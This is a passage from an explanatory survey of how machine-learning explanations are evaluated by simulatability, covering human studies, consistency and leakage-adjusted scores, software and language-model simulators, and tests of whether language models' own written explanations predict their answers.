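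The other results don't show that the explanations were useless, because the intervals are so wide. The composite method's effect on film reviews could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. The two significant gains are also uncertain. If none of the explanations had any effect, 20 comparisons would still produce one significant result on average, and neither gain would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The gain for LIME probably rests on only three or four students, since they gave 179 responses and each could give at most 64. The prototype method also replaces the last layer of the network, so its readers were predicting a slightly different model. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals.

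One example from the study shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were also replaced, the network switched to negative. The anchor gives a condition that is enough for a positive classification, but readers needed to know what the network does when that condition isn't met. Across all the methods, people gave only 7 right answers out of 13 after seeing the explanations.

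The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict whether they would get the counterfactual question right. On film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was nearly the same. A modest relationship is therefore still possible. But students rated the composite explanations among the best on both datasets, even though the composite method produced no clear gain in accuracy.

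### Giving explanations to different people

Colin and colleagues object that every reader in this experiment predicted first without explanations and then with them. Seeing the same examples a second time may help people even if the explanations are worthless, in which case the gains would overstate how much the explanations help.

In their own study of image classifiers, each person therefore belonged to only one group. Some saw heat maps from one of six explanation methods, some saw no explanations, and others saw sham heat maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. The sham group was included to check whether simply having something extra to look at makes people pay more attention. People studied five images with the classifier's decisions, predicted its decisions on seven new images without any explanations, and repeated this twice with other images.

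There were three tasks, with about 240 people in each. The first used a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. For the dogs and foxes, the classifier was wrong on half of the images. Colin and colleagues didn't balance the leaves in this way because they didn't expect ordinary people to know the answers. These are the average accuracies over the three rounds:

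| Task | No explanation | Sham heat map | Best real method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) |

On each of the first two tasks, three of the six methods were clearly better than no explanation. A 21-point gain on huskies and wolves is much larger than any Hase and Bansal found, and the sham results suggest that extra attention doesn't account for it. But none of the methods helped with foxes.

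Colin and colleagues think this is because heat maps show which part of an image the classifier uses, but not what about that part matters. If a heat map highlights snow behind a wolf, the reader can guess the rule, but if it highlights a fox's ears, the reader doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. The more alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, the less the heat maps helped. The evidence from three tasks is only suggestive, but this would also explain why many people did badly in Baer's study even with perfectly correct heat maps. Those heat maps showed people where to look on the curve, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley.

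### Other ways to control for what readers know

Baer and colleagues ruled out label guessing by using invented curves, but good predictions didn't always mean that people understood the rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heat maps, 12 named the right pattern when asked what the AI used, nine named a wrong one and two gave none. Some of the nine may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether the least correct heat maps made people's predictions worse or just didn't help.

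Another approach is to ask people separately about the world and about the model. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did this with house prices and 236 participants in four groups. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how important each feature was. The other two saw counterfactuals, which showed feature values that would change the predicted price, either as single values or as ranges.

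While the AI's prediction and its explanation were on screen, the group with ranges estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations. Then the researchers removed both and asked everyone to estimate the true price and the price the AI would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either answer. Röber and colleagues count the earlier improvement as better understanding of the model, but I think it shows only that people made better use of a prediction they could see. The group with ranges also chose more often to let the AI set the price, although they were no better at predicting its price.

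In other experiments, people predict whether a system will be right. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl ran one in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, using a system that answers questions requiring several facts. The system got about 91% of its questions right, so anyone who always predicted "correct" would have scored about 91%. The researchers chose 50 questions that it got right and 50 that it got wrong, which reduced that score to 50%.

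The explanations split each question into simpler ones and showed the system's answers to them. Fifty people saw different questions under different conditions, so nobody judged the same question twice. Their accuracy was 58.2% when they saw only the question and the system's answer, and 63.5% when they also saw the simpler questions and their answers. It was 56.6% when they saw the simpler questions without the answers, so the benefit came from seeing how the system answered them. The gain of about five points was small but statistically significant, and an unbalanced test could easily have missed it. Researchers have since compared results with and without explanations to study how language models explain their own answers, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*.

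### When a person runs the tree

A computer can apply a decision tree without a human reader, but in practice the people affected by a model may have to read the tree themselves. The tree's fidelity when people apply it can differ from its fidelity when a computer does.

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, studied this with 57 psychology students at Cardiff University. They told the students that an AI could predict a wine's region almost perfectly from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity, and asked them to do the same. Three groups each had a decision tree of a different depth (one, two or three questions), and a fourth had no tree. Everyone practised on 60 wines with feedback, then classified 60 without feedback. The groups with trees then classified another 60 without the tree.

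Students with a tree were much more accurate than those without one, but the depth of the tree made little difference. A deeper tree usually has higher fidelity when a computer runs it, but any such advantage largely disappeared when students used the trees themselves. Students with the deepest tree took about three times as long as those with the shallowest, yet they reported the most trust in the AI and the best understanding of it. All three groups got worse when they no longer had their tree.

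The experiment has weaknesses as a test of fidelity. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each tree matched the AI, and they suggest that the task was too easy to separate the groups. They also didn't distinguish the AI's decisions from the wines' true regions, so a student who learned to classify wine would have scored as well as one who learned how the AI classified it. Hase and Bansal's balancing addresses this last problem.

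In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people a decision tree and asked for its output on one input. A computer always gets this right. Of the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried, 717 (77%) answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People made more errors when the input took more steps to trace through the tree.

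This lets us estimate what happens when the tree is also an imperfect copy of another model. Let F be the tree's fidelity and r the share of inputs on which a reader follows it correctly. With two classes, a reader who makes a slip gives the opposite of the tree's answer, which matches the target model whenever the tree itself doesn't. If slips are equally common on both kinds of input, simulation accuracy is

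S = Fr + (1 − F)(1 − r)

If people read a tree with 90% fidelity as accurately as in Slack's study, they would match the model on 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 72% of inputs. By the same formula, a simpler tree can be the better explanation despite lower fidelity. If people follow a small tree with 85% fidelity correctly 95% of the time, they match the model on 81.5% of inputs, compared with 77% for a larger tree with 95% fidelity that they follow correctly only 80% of the time.

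*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measured both kinds of fidelity on the same inputs. The researchers trained neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines, and chose test inputs so that each explanation matched the network on exactly 90% of them. The 340 participants saw either a decision tree, the weights of a linear model or a mixture of the two. The screen didn't show the explanation's prediction, so people had to work it out. Those with a tree matched the network on 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. By the formula, they followed the tree correctly about 86% and 81% of the time. The participants were also better than average at reading explanations, because the researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

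When the tree was hidden, the same people matched the network on only 63.9% of inputs in both tasks, so much of the benefit depended on seeing the tree. The form of the explanation also mattered. In the mushroom task, people who could see the linear weights matched the network on 65.6% of inputs, 13 percentage points less than those who could see the tree, although both explanations had a fidelity of 90% when a computer ran them.

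Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, in which people try to reverse the network's decision by changing one feature as little as possible. On wines, people with trees succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for people with weights. Those with trees tended to make smaller changes, probably because they remembered the tree's thresholds and moved a value just past one, but the network's threshold was often different. A tree can therefore match a network on 90% of ordinary inputs and still be unreliable for predicting how far an input must change to reverse the network's decision.

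## Using software in place of human readers

Tests on people are slow, expensive and imprecise. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses, but the margin of error for each explanation method was still around ten percentage points. Halving it would take about four times as many responses. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* points out that most studies therefore compare only a few explanation methods, usually with default settings. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, add that specialists such as doctors often have little time to take part. Some jobs are also too big for people. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, cite a project that produced an explanation for every neuron in a language model.

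Researchers have tried replacing the human reader with a simple count, a small model trained for the job, or a general-purpose language model.

### Counting decisions that share an explanation

If an explanation is enough to predict a decision, inputs with the same explanation should get the same decision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this into a measure called consistency. For an input x with explanation e(x), it is

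C(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

where x′ is another input from the evaluation distribution. Averaging C(x) over all inputs gives the consistency of the explanation method.

Suppose the bank highlights "credit history: 4 years" on 100 applications, of which f rejects 60 and approves 40. Consistency is 0.6 for the rejected applicants and 0.4 for the others, so the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Someone who saw only the highlight and answered "reject" at random 60% of the time would also be right 52% of the time. Someone who always answered "reject" would be right more often, 60% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the best possible guesser's error rate is at least half the random guesser's and at most equal to it. So if consistency is 0.9, the best guesser would be right 90% to 95% of the time.

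In practice the bank has a limited sample. For each applicant, it finds the others with the same explanation and calculates the share who got the same decision. An applicant whose explanation is unique scores 0. Here are eight applicants:

| Highlighted entry | Decisions of f | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| missed payments: 3 | reject, reject, reject | 1, 1, 1 |
| credit history: 4 years | reject, approve, approve | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
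| income: 95,000 | approve | 0 |
| income: 98,000 | approve | 0 |

The scores add up to 4, so the estimate is 4/8 = 0.5. If the notices read "income: over 90,000" instead, the last two applicants would have the same explanation and score 1 each, and the estimate would rise to 0.75.

Readers' preconceptions don't affect this count. Nguyen's workers didn't expect "quentin" to push a film review towards "positive", but if f classified every review in which "quentin" was the highlighted word as positive, that highlight would have perfect consistency.

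Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency for a simple linear model that classified film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews:

| What the explanation highlights | Estimated consistency |
| --- | --- |
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 |
| An anchor | 0.54 |
| The first word | 0.37 |
| Every word | 0 |

The first three rows are in a sensible order. The last row's estimate of 0 is an artefact of no review appearing twice. Two identical reviews would always get the same decision, so the true consistency is 1. Explanations that appear only once are also how the first word could score below 0.5, which is about what an uninformative highlight would score if it recurred often and f's decisions were evenly split.

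The number of inputs needed therefore grows with the number of different explanations. When Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree as its own explanation, the true consistency was 1. A few inputs were enough to show this for a tree with 64 leaves, but with 2,048 leaves the estimate took 4,300 inputs to reach even 0.9. If explanations never repeat, no sample is enough to distinguish a perfectly consistent method from one with a consistency of 0.5.

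Two inputs with the same SHAP values must get the same decision, because the values add up to the model's output. But exact values almost never repeat, and on census records the consistency estimate was only 0.02. Rounding the values raised the estimate to as much as 0.95, while keeping only their signs gave 0.68 and keeping only the order of the features gave 0.15. A consistency score for SHAP is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state how they grouped the explanations.

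The score also needs a reference predictor. If f rejects 5% of applicants and the bank sends everyone the same blank notice, consistency is still 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An explanation that only marks every rejected application with a red dot scores a perfect 1.

A stricter companion measure, sufficiency, also tests an explanation on inputs that fit it but were given a different explanation. If "missed payments: 3" explains one rejection, f should also reject an applicant with three missed payments whose own notice highlights something else. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as average precision. Measuring sufficiency requires a clear test of which inputs an explanation covers, so *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, reports it only for methods that produce rules.

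### Training a small model as the reader

Counting exact repeats doesn't work for written explanations because hardly any two are identical, but a trained simulator can learn from similar ones. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a fairly small language model, to predict a target model's answers from the question and a written explanation. During training they randomly left out the question or the explanation, so the same simulator could also predict from either one alone.

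They use these predictions to deal with explanations that give away the answer. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator gets the target's answer right from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is

LAS = (G₁ + G₀) / 2

where G₁ is the gain in simulation accuracy from adding the explanation to the question when the explanation leaks, and G₀ is the gain when it doesn't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and they raise accuracy from 80% to 99%. The other 100 mislead the simulator and lower its accuracy from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 16.1 points, but LAS is only (19 − 10)/2 = 4.5, because both groups count equally.

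Here are the results on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The target models were also versions of T5, except in the first row, where the simulator predicted people's answers from people's explanations.

| How the explanation arises | Simulation accuracy | LAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person explains the answer | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| The model writes a reason for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
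| The model writes one reason, then chooses | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| The model explains the answer it chose | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| The model writes a reason without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The fourth method has the highest simulation accuracy, but its LAS is indistinguishable from zero. About 86% of its explanations leaked. Human-written explanations leaked about as often, and Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They only want to keep it from determining the score.

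The adjustment works less well when nearly all the explanations leak. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats this criticism. On Hase and colleagues' other dataset, about 97% of the human explanations leaked, so half of the score depended on the remaining 3%.

Another solution is to withhold explanations during the test. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), a "student" model gets explanations only while it learns to imitate the target model, so they can't reveal the test answers. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein do provide explanations at test time. They compared simulators trained with and without highlights, and found that highlights raised the F-score by up to 7.9 points. They argue that highlights can't leak answers because they add no information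 to the text, but the choice of which words to highlight can itself carry information. For example, a method that highlighted the first word for one class and the last word for the other would reveal every answer.

### How well trained simulators match people

To check their T5 simulator, three LAS researchers predicted the model's outputs themselves on 600 examples, less than 1% of the data, giving 1,800 responses. In 78% of cases they agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked, with a rank correlation of 0.53.

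Agreement on whether an explanation *helped* was much weaker. Each example scores 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The researchers' scores matched T5's 58.5% of the time, compared with 49% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.18. The rank correlation was 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human reader. The reader could often already predict the answer from the question alone.

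T5 may still be useful for comparing averages over thousands of explanations, but these figures give little reason to trust its result for any single one. People were also better than T5 at predicting people's answers but worse at predicting the models' answers, which came from other versions of T5. The average difference was 12.8 points. A simulator that resembles the target model may need less explanation than a person would.

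*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* calls its version of this test SimEvals. The researchers train a new software agent for each type of explanation, giving it the same information that a person in a study would see, and measure its accuracy on new cases. They compared agents with the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment on census records:

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | Students |
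| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same for agents and students, but two random orderings of three items would match one time in six, and only LIME's gain was statistically significant among the students. The agents also had an easier task, because they received an explanation of each test input and the students didn't. LIME's weights roughly reconstruct the model's output near an input, which may be how the agent reached 100%.

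The better evidence comes from a task in which people predict whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output. Agents had done far better with LIME than with SHAP. The researchers then tested 80 crowd workers, 20 for each type of explanation. Average accuracy was 69.4% with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% with no explanation, so the large gap in agents' accuracy between LIME and SHAP corresponded to a large gap in people's accuracy. A follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), compared SimEvals with an earlier study of people detecting fraud. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods, but this agreement is weak support because the study of people was small.

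The SimEvals paper recommends using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, but warns against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy. An agent can learn to use any regular pattern, including one that people would never notice. If the bank replaced every highlighted entry with a code number, an agent could still learn the code, but applicants couldn't read their notices.

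### Prompting a language model

A general-purpose language model can process ordinary language, so researchers can give it the same instructions and explanations they would give a person, without training it for the task. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues used seven language models to repeat a study in which people had rated explanations and predicted an app's decisions, such as whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but which conclusions they reproduced depended on the model and on whether its input included its earlier answers.

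Mills and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of test. The language model GPT-4 read questions that a smaller model had answered, along with explanations of those answers. It then predicted the smaller model's probability of answering "yes" to new questions, which came without explanations. The questions covered topics such as moral dilemmas and had no objectively correct answers, so GPT-4 couldn't succeed by guessing the correct one. Averaged over all topics, none of the explanation methods improved its predictions.

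Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models to evaluate concept-based explanations. These describe a model's internal calculations in terms of "concepts", each usually presented as a short list of related words. For a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, one concept was "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel". The test has three phases:

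1. The simulator gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It gets 20 texts with the target model's decisions. Some versions also show how much each concept contributed to each decision.
3. It predicts the target model's decisions on 20 new texts, without explanations.

The score is simulation accuracy. The target model was wrong on half of the 40 texts, to make guessing the true label less profitable.

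Using software is very cheap. The researchers ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o mini for about $7. Those runs included nearly half a million predictions, which would have cost almost $15,000 at the three cents each that Nguyen paid.

Explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator was given the real class names. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself, so they also ran versions with anonymous labels, such as "Class_1" in place of "surgeon". The simulator then had to work out what each label meant, and explanations clearly helped. The explanation methods ranked in nearly the same order with all three simulators tested, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown the order would be the same with people.

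### High scores without any explanation

In September 2026, some of the same researchers published *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues), a replication with different target models and simulators. It found broadly the same ranking of concept methods. It also tested written reasons and LIME's word scores, using four simulators and six datasets.

With real class names, explanations again made little difference. For three of the four simulators, concepts mostly added one to three points. LIME's word scores gave a significant gain with only one simulator, and written reasons gave no reliable gain with any. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations.

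Given only the task description and the class names, the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, compared with 0.5 for always giving the true label.

A score of 0.7 means the simulator matched at least 40% of the target's mistakes without having seen any of its decisions. Let s be the share of the target's *correct* decisions that the simulator matches, and t the share of its *wrong* decisions that it matches. There are equal numbers of each, so the score is (s + t)/2. Always giving the true label makes s = 1 and t = 0, for a score of 0.5. For a score of 0.7, s + t must be 1.4, and since s can't be more than 1, t must be at least 0.4. If the simulator matched only 90% of the correct decisions, it must have matched half of the mistakes.

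The likely reason is that both models are misled by the same texts, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's. As with the loan officer, balancing the test doesn't remove this advantage. A researcher who saw only the score of 0.7 might have credited it to the explanations.

On IMDB film reviews, the simulators took the simpler kind of shortcut by classifying the reviews themselves instead of predicting how the target model would classify them. They matched the target model only 45% to 53% of the time, with or without explanations. With just the task description and class names, they gave the true sentiment over 90% of the time.

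Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators' predictions depend mainly on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change them only slightly. They call this the shortcut hypothesis and give several more pieces of evidence:

- Predictions from any two versions of the prompt agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when one had no examples or explanations.
- For dentists, one concept method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for the class, while another listed only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on the group of occupations that included dentists.
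- Telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.
- Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

### When hidden labels reward the wrong explanation

Replacing the class names with anonymous labels was meant to force the simulator to use the explanations. The replication tested this with an explanation that names the predicted class and nothing else. When the simulator can already see that the target chose "surgeon", the concept "surgeon" adds no information, and the score was within 0.2 points of the score with no explanation. But when the label is "Class_0", the same concept reveals that "Class_0" means surgeon, so the simulator can go back to classifying the biographies itself.

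With hidden labels, this empty explanation scored 13.8 points more than no explanation and 2.2 points more than the best real concept method. The best real method therefore gained 11.6 points over no explanation, compared with about two points when the class names were visible. Much of that larger gain probably came from decoding the labels, which doesn't show how the target model differs from any other competent classifier. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since "scalpel" and "operating theatre" reveal the class almost as well. This comparison used one simulator and covered only concept-based explanations.

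They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline whenever labels are hidden. They also recommend:

- testing more of the target model's mistakes
- using new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself
- using several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately
- running enough repetitions for stable estimates, and reporting the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.

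Even if the test included more of the target's mistakes, researchers would need to measure the simulator's accuracy without explanations, because the simulator may make the same mistakes as the target.

The researchers caution that their evidence doesn't show that simulators fail to use explanations. The explanations may contain little information that the simulator didn't already have. In their hidden-label test, naming the class raised the simulator's score by 13.8 points, which shows that a simulator can use an explanation when it needs one. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering. A larger model might make better use of explanations, or it might be even better at solving the task without them.

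One way to separate these possibilities is to give the simulator an explanation known to be correct and useful. When Mills and colleagues did this with GPT-4, its predictions on new questions improved. So when the real explanations in their benchmark didn't help, the problem was more likely the explanations than GPT-4's ability to use them.

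## Predicting a language model from its own written explanations

When a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer, the explanation usually states the answer, often explicitly ("so the answer is yes"). This rules out forward simulation, so the test has to use changed inputs, as in counterfactual simulation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to do this with free-form written explanations. They also had a practical motive. People don't want to read an explanation of every answer, so a good explanation should let them anticipate answers they haven't seen.

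### Working out what an explanation implies

The test has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that it should settle.
3. A simulator reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and works out which answer, if any, they imply for each related question.
4. The target model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the implied ones.

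In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork and that a BLT contains bacon. That implies it should also be hard to find pork belly there, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't. The table adds three invented questions and answers to this real one:

| Related question | Implied answer | GPT-4's answer | Match? |
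| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | yes | no | no |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca? | yes | yes | yes |
| Do most restaurants in Marrakesh serve ham? | no | no | yes |
| Is it hard to find couscous in Casablanca? | none | no | not counted |

The explanation doesn't mention couscous. A reader may well know that couscous is easy to find in Morocco, but the explanation doesn't imply it, so the simulator has to leave the question out.

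Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's real ones:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)]

Here C* is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the implied answer and f(x′) is the model's answer. The formula measures fidelity only on the questions the explanation covers, like the precision of an anchor. In the example, this fidelity is 2/3, or 67%.

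Generality measures how varied the covered questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring words like "is" and "in". The pork belly and pizza questions share three words out of seven, for a similarity of 0.43, and neither shares any with the Marrakesh question. The average over the three pairs is 0.14, so generality is 0.86. If the third question had been "Is it hard to find ham in Casablanca?", generality would have been 0.52.

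Generality doesn't measure how many questions an explanation settles, so two explanations that cover equally varied questions get the same score even if one settles far fewer.

Simulators may fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge, such as the fact that Marrakesh is in Morocco, and this can count against an honest explanation. Given "omnivores can use chopsticks", a simulator would infer that pigs can, but a model that wrongly classed pigs as non-omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that some of Chen and colleagues' questions test knowledge more than explanations. In one case, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and nobody can predict the model's answer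 without knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

### The results from 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The other task was to choose which of two replies to a post people had preferred. The models either reasoned in writing before answering (chain of thought) or answered first and then justified the answer (a post-hoc explanation). Crowd workers acted as simulators for StrategyQA and GPT-4 did so for the preference task. These are the precision scores:

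| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.01). Raters agreed with each other much more than that (0.39), so noisy ratings don't explain the low correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more predictive.

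To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the simulators were using the explanations.

The study has no baseline without explanations. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers would have matched the models about 76% of the time, compared with an average precision of 80%. In half of the preference-task tests, GPT-4 was predicting its own choices and might have done well without any explanation. The studies from 2026 all measure the gain over such a baseline.

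### People and language models as simulators

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) again used StrategyQA, with explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made the related questions in seven ways. In three, language models wrote the questions freely, and the other four used specific edits, such as replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some".

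The 28 volunteers, all students, saw only GPT-4's answers. They predicted 61.4% correctly without explanations and 63.4% with explanations. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance unless people changed very few of their predictions. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous. The researchers give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can distract people from a correct prediction.

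The gains for language models look far larger. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the simulator and 15 points when GPT-4.1 was. But these simulators could decline to guess, and the score counted that as a wrong answer. The table shows what happened with GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and related questions written by GPT-4:

| Simulator | Questions attempted | Correct among those attempted | Correct among all |
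| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no explanation | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with explanation | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1, no explanation | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with explanation | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

Most of the gain came from the simulators attempting more questions. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined to answer, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 7 instead of 15 for GPT-4.1. Even those smaller gains may be too high, since a simulator forced to guess might do better than chance. The human participants had to answer every question, so their results aren't comparable with the simulators' results.

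The language models were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would have matched 50% of the time.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared written reasoning with feature attributions turned into sentences. The target models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and the simulator, GPT-5 mini, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The 1,204 question pairs included questions that the passage didn't answer.

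For the attributions, a program altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer. A fixed template then turned the result into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most important sentence. The table gives the gain in percentage points over no explanation, counting a prediction as correct only if it was the same as the model's answer:

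| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Rewriting the attributions in more fluent language removed most of their value, perhaps because the rewriter had to condense the evidence into one short sentence. Chain of thought did far better than post-hoc explanations, although the January study had found them about equal.

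One case suggests why chain of thought helped so much. The simulator had to predict a model's answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" Without an explanation, it predicted that the model would give a date. With the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. But that fact is about the passage, so it would help someone predict any careful reader's answer, not just this model's.

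Hong and Roth tested this by giving the simulator one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on which model wrote the reasoning.

### Eighteen models on seven datasets

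*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the largest of these studies, covers 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025. The researchers turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The changed input was usually another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the medically inconsistent patients that some automatic methods produce.

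Five language models acted as simulators. They saw the original case, the model's answer and the changed case, and predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. Because there is less to gain when the baseline is high, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is simulation accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it. For GPT-5.2 the two were 72.5% and 82.05%, so the normalised gain is 9.55/27.5 = 35%. The formula has the same form as Target-Model Skill, with the simulator that lacks the explanation as the reference predictor.

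| Models | Accuracy without explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3, six sizes from 0.6B to 32B | 65.7–72.9% | 3.8–10.3 | 11–36% |
| Gemma 3, four sizes from 1B to 27B | 63.8–71.6% | 6.3–10.8 | 18–37% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 | 69.5–72.5% | 9.5–10.0 | 33–35% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 72.0–74.0% | 7.4–9.3 | 27–34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | 71.6–74.6% | 7.8–8.1 | 28–31% |

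Explanations helped predict every model's decisions, though they helped least for the smallest models. Above a modest size, larger models didn't consistently score higher, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score.

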